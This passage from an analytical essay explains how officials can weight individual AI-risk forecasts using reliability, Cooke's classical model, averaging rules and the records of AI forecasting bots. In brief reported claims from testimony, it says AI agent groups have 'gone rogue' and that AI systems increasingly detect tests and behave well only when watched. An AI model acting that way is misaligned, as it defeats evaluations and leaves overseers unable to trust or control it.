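The formula implies that two random halves of a 121-question record should correlate at about 0.79, close to the 0.75 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found. For five questions the reliability is only 0.23, so luck would account for most of the differences between people's scores.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher starts from an aggregate forecast of 10% for some disaster, based on the independent impressions of many people who have studied it. A prophet says 90%. The researcher would give the prophet a weight of 30%, the figure in Ngo's calculation, if an excellent record were certain to reflect skill. She multiplies that weight by the reliability of the record and moves that fraction of the way from the aggregate towards the prophet's forecast.

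| Resolved predictions | Reliability | Weight on the prophet | Researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 7% | 16% |
| 30 | 0.65 | 19% | 25% |
| 121 | 0.88 | 26% | 31% |

The 16% estimate is probably too high for a real prophet, because it assumes that the five predictions were accurate, that nobody selected them for being right, and that they concerned separate questions of the same kind as the disaster. If all five rested on a single judgement, the reliability would be about 0.06 and the estimate about 11%.

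Private information can change the researcher's estimate more than the record does. Suppose the prophet has already said 90%, then shows her an unpublished test result that is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises from 16% to about 36%. Following Lewis, she should also ask how other specialists would interpret the result. If she expects them to put that ratio at only 1.5, her estimate rises to only about 22%. If the prophet's 90% already reflected the test, she should find out what the prophet would have said without it and start from that figure.

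A good argument works similarly, except that she can check it herself. If she finds an argument sound and it doubles the odds of disaster, her estimate would rise from 16% to about 27%, whoever made the argument. But if the argument has been public for years, the people behind the aggregate have probably already accounted for it, and she should move much less. If she finds a serious mistake in it, she should give the prophet's 90% less than its 7% weight, because that number rested partly on the argument.

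## How policymakers can weight individual predictions

A researcher can spend months deciding how far to trust a forecaster, but officials usually have less time, and other people choose which predictions reach them. In the second half of 2026, American officials received predictions about AI mainly through testimony, open letters and company proposals.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week later he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N.*).

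In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI would carry out the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). He asked for much more transparency from AI companies, and for the government to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. He called automated research "a recipe for disaster", but in his five-minute talk he gave no probability of disaster, which a senator would need to judge the proposed cut.

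Open letters carry more names and fewer numbers. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center.)

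The statement contains no date or probability, so a legislator has nothing to average with other forecasts. She can check some of the charges, such as the claim that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. She can't infer a forecast from the signatures either. The sceptic Gary Marcus signed alongside Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree this much are unlikely to share errors, so their agreement is some evidence about the company's conduct, but they don't agree about the future.

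Several signatories hold Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that one of the main findings of research on experts is that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. A prize in economics is more relevant to the July 2026 letter in which more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could reshape the global economy (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*).

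On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

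Such a rule reduces the need for deference because it depends on what AI can do, not on forecasts of when it will be able to do it. Officials would still have to decide where to set the limits, and they should consider that OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its rivals. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which would be good evidence of sincerity if outsiders could confirm the cost.

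### Status and tested accuracy

Officials often choose advisers by reputation. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy among 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. At each of six workshops, participants introduced themselves, then rated how well they expected everyone, including themselves, to answer five to ten factual questions in their own field. The facts came from sources such as unpublished experiments. Participants answered privately, discussed the answers and then answered again.

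Participants' ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. In some workshops, most participants had never met and rated each other based on introductions of about a minute. So an official who asks a witness how expert they are will mostly learn how the witness's colleagues would rate them.

The status ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Correlations between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative figure means that higher-status people were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but the workshops were small, and with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, was about −0.18 both before and after discussion. Status may therefore be about as good a signal as intelligence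 was in the Good Judgment Project.

Burgman and colleagues found that averaging a group's answers after discussion was a better option than relying on its most respected member. The average was about as accurate as that person's answer, or more accurate, in every workshop but one, where it was slightly worse. Each group also had at least one member who was consistently fairly accurate, but only testing could reveal who it was. The questions were about existing facts, which are easier to test than forecasts, so the results are stronger evidence for testing advisers than for any particular way of forecasting AI.

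### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for turning test results into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It works in five steps.

1. Analysts write calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn and the experts do not. *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, an American study, used 14 questions based on unpublished data.
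2. For every question, including the ones the analysts really want answered, each expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, 50% that it lies below the middle one and 95% that it lies below the high one.
3. Analysts score calibration. Over many questions, 5% of the truths should fall below a good expert's low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this one did.
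4. Analysts score information, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who spread the probability evenly over all plausible values would score 0.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The combined answer is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

Both scores use the formula D = Σ a × ln(a/b), which measures how far the proportions a are from the proportions b. For calibration, a is the share of true values that fell in each of the four intervals, and b is 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With N questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability in step 3. For information, a is 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and b is the share of the plausible values that each interval covers.

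Suppose three experts answer 14 questions. In the table, the 90% range runs from the low value to the high value, and I assume the true answers fall about evenly above and below the middle value.

| Expert | Truths outside the 90% range | Plausible values the range covers | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 of 14 | 40% | 0.97 | 0.55 | 44% |
| Sharper | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.57 | 1.15 | 54% |
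| Overconfident | 6 of 14 | 10% | 0.02 | 1.76 | 2% |

The second expert gets the most weight because their ranges are half as wide as the first expert's, despite one more miss. The third expert has the narrowest ranges but misses so often that they get almost no weight, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude this expert altogether.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies. They used most of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined answers. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Answers combined with Cooke's weights were roughly twice as informative as those from equal weights, but less well calibrated. An official who fears overconfidence more than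 vagueness might therefore prefer equal weights.

Earlier evidence for performance weights was weaker. When the decision analyst Robert Clemen reanalysed 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time, performance weights beat equal weights in only nine. Chance would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time. Clemen also criticised tests that used the same questions to set and judge the weights, because they overstate how well the weights perform.

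The calibration questions also have to resemble the question policymakers want answered. Someone assessing AI forecasters could ask them to predict unpublished safety test results or next quarter's company revenues, but, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their scores might be weak evidence of how well they forecast long-run risk. Fourteen questions are too few to show whether a person who says 0.4% is well calibrated, because an event with that probability happens on average once in 250 cases.

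Burgman and colleagues also consider the practical problems of who should set the tests and how to persuade experts to take them. They argue that the people who need the facts have both the right and the responsibility to test, and only one of their 124 participants refused to let them use the answers. A famous chief executive has more to lose from a public score than a weed ecologist does, so legislators should expect more refusals from executives.

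### Two ways to average

Even after agreeing on the weights, two officials can reach different conclusions because they combine the forecasts differently. Suppose a panel gives a 0.4% chance of some AI disaster within ten years, and a prophet gives 20%. The officials give the prophet a weight of 0.05, slightly less than a record of five accurate predictions would justify. The first official averages the probabilities:

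0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.4%

The second method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 0.4% is odds of 1 to 249 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The natural logarithms of these odds are −5.52 and −1.39, and their weighted average is −5.31. That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 203, or a probability of 0.5%.

If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 1%, the first official should act and the second should not. The forecaster needs a weight of only 3% to bring the combined estimate to 1% under the first rule, but 22% under the second.

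Averaging probabilities is correct if officials think there is a 5% chance that the individual forecaster's understanding of AI is right and a 95% chance that the panel's is. The disaster has a 20% chance if the forecaster is right and a 0.4% chance if the panel is, so its overall chance is 1.4% by the ordinary rules of probability. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if everyone has seen much the same evidence and the estimates differ mainly through errors of judgement, because it treats the difference between 0.4% and 0.04% as large. If the panel, the forecaster and the official all then learn something that triples the odds, averaging log-odds gives the same answer whether the official combines the estimates before or after updating, while averaging probabilities does not.

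A determined speaker could exploit either rule. Averaging probabilities rewards exaggeration. If the prophet raises the claim from 20% to 99%, the average probability jumps to 5.3%, while the log-odds average rises only to 0.7%. Averaging log-odds fails when a forecast is exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity. If Jensen Huang's 0% gets any weight, the combined estimate is 0%, whatever everyone else says. With averaged probabilities, a weight of 0.05 on Huang's zero would only lower an estimate of 10% to 9.5%. Officials who average log-odds should replace forecasts of 0% and 100% with less extreme values.

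The panel's own combined figure can hide the same problem. If 18 of 20 members say 0.4% and two say 10%, the median is 0.4% but the mean is 1.4%, even before an individual forecaster's prediction is added. Officials should ask a panel for the spread of its answers and combine them using both the median and the mean. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice between them doesn't affect the decision.

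### Cheap precautions, inquiries and false alarms

The threshold C/L, a precaution's cost divided by the disaster's, applies only if the precaution always works. If it removes a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(eL). If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a $5 billion precaution that halves the risk has a threshold of 1%, while a $50 million reporting rule that removes 2% of the risk has a threshold of 0.25%. The panel's 0.4% is enough to justify the reporting rule, so officials can adopt it without deciding how much to trust the individual forecaster.

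An inquiry is another response that takes few resources, and it can settle the disagreement between the two officials. Suppose the inquiry would find something alarming 60% of the time if the disaster is coming and 5% of the time if it is not.

| | Averaged probabilities | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inquiry | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| After an alarming result | 14% | 5.6% |
| After a reassuring result | 0.6% | 0.2% |

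Both officials should buy the $5 billion precaution if the inquiry's result is alarming but not if it is reassuring. The inquiry is worth up to about $1.2 billion to the official who averages log-odds and about $2 billion to the other. A forecaster's prediction can therefore carry too little weight to justify the precaution but enough to justify the inquiry, provided that it finishes in time to act.

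Granting Kokotajlo's request for transparency would help senators judge his larger request, that companies move most of their research computing to other uses. He told senators that several groups of AI agents had gone rogue, but that the evaluator METR had been able to investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. Giving investigators access is a much smaller demand on the companies than moving the computing, and the findings would help senators decide whether the larger step is justified. Kokotajlo argues that moving the computing would also bring benefits, such as lower prices for consumers and more computing power for safety research. If so, it would be less of a sacrifice than it looks.

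Acting on every alarm would be expensive. Suppose that officials hear 20 such warnings a year about different dangers, each with a 0.5% chance of being real. Buying the $5 billion precaution every time would cost $100 billion and prevent about $49 billion of expected losses. Officials could instead investigate each warning for $100 million, or $2 billion in all, and buy the precaution only when an inquiry found something alarming. About one in 20 would, bringing the total cost to about $7 billion. The inquiries would miss 40% of the real dangers, so this approach would prevent about $29 billion of expected losses.

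US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line on warnings. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Bessent wants AI companies to take responsibility for their risks, and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. A warning can be accurate even if the person giving it has no solution, but officials can compare costs with benefits only once somebody proposes a measure. Even a fairly low probability of harm would justify a measure like a shared warning system.

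### Panels, platforms and AI forecasters

Officials can start from group forecasts rather than one person's prediction. Standing panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel show the range of informed opinion but report only occasionally. Prediction platforms update daily. Metaculus, one of the largest, lets anyone forecast and publishes a combined forecast that gives more weight to recent predictions. That combined forecast has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

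AI systems can now forecast too, and they have improved very quickly. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best-performing AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. To calculate the score, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The table uses figures from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its last column converts each score into the bots' average shortfall in probability.

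| Season | Bot team's score | Probability given to the outcome, compared with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the right bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

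In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, humans came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By September, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). De Neufville thought in 2025 that AI forecasters could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results are consistent with this view.

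In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters overall on its test, ForecastBench, though this does not prove that they are equal. Half of the test's questions are about data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction platforms. The institute reports that a system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. It also cautions that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

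Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to that comparison because the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas their usual method depends on discussion and updating. It also complains that some questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with the decisions that governments face. The objection about teamwork is strong, because the Good Judgment Project's own experiment showed that teams forecast better. Good Judgment also cites professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but the spring and summer results have made that point out of date.

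A further objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of the results, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copied prices may still satisfy an official who wants a good number with little effort, but they add nothing where a market exists. Most long-range questions about AI have no market, and a copying system's accuracy on market questions is weak evidence of how well it will answer them.

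Nearly all of these questions resolved within months, so the results can't show that AI systems forecast the 2040s any better than Hinton does. Systems built on the same few models probably share errors, and an AI company's model is an awkward source for a forecast about regulating that company. The main advantage of AI systems for officials is that they can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. AI researchers' forecasts moved by decades when a survey described full automation differently. Officials can ask an AI system the same question in two wordings and discard the answers if they disagree.

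Policymakers can easily use several sources of forecasts together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and AI systems side by side, with written reasons from three AI forecasting companies, though the experts' forecasts cover only six of the events. If all three sources give an event about a 2% chance and an individual forecaster gives it 40%, an official can ask the forecaster to explain the difference.

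### Questions to put to a prophet

Before a hearing, officials could ask a forecaster to answer questions in writing. The most basic question is which event the forecaster predicts, by what date, and with what probability. Officials should ask for probabilities by several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2040, so that some predictions resolve while the forecaster is still advising governments. Kokotajlo's 50% by the end of 2028 has a number and a date, but senators would also need a test for deciding whether AI is doing "the whole research process". They should then ask for the probability of serious harm if that happens, both with and without the measure proposed to Congress. The difference between those two probabilities is the forecaster's estimate of how much the measure would reduce the risk. A forecaster who can't estimate this has given a warning, but not yet a reason to choose one policy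 over another.

A legislator's staff should also ask forecasters for every past prediction, including the failures, and search for any they left out. Public trackers such as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which links archived news reports to the predictions they bear on, can help. For example, it lists under Hinton's claim an August 2026 article on how AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. For most forecasters, the resulting list will be too short to reveal much about their skill. Committees could lengthen it by asking every witness the same ten or fifteen questions about the coming year and publishing the scores when they invite the witnesses back.

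When policymakers ask about a forecaster's interests, they should cover shares, salary, funding and reputation, and whether the forecaster has told investors the same thing. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about the dangers of self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Both claims can be true, because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. A legislator would learn more by comparing the probability of disaster that a company gives Congress with the one it gives its shareholders.

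Finally, an official should ask what would change the forecast, in either direction. Kokotajlo says that AI systems increasingly know when people are testing them, so good behaviour in tests will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations. If so, a reassuring test result should barely lower anyone's estimate of the danger, and senators should ask him which observation would lower his, and by how much. He has already said that if companies were slowing down, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards. He could also say, for example, what an investigator with months of access would have to find for him to halve his estimate of the danger.
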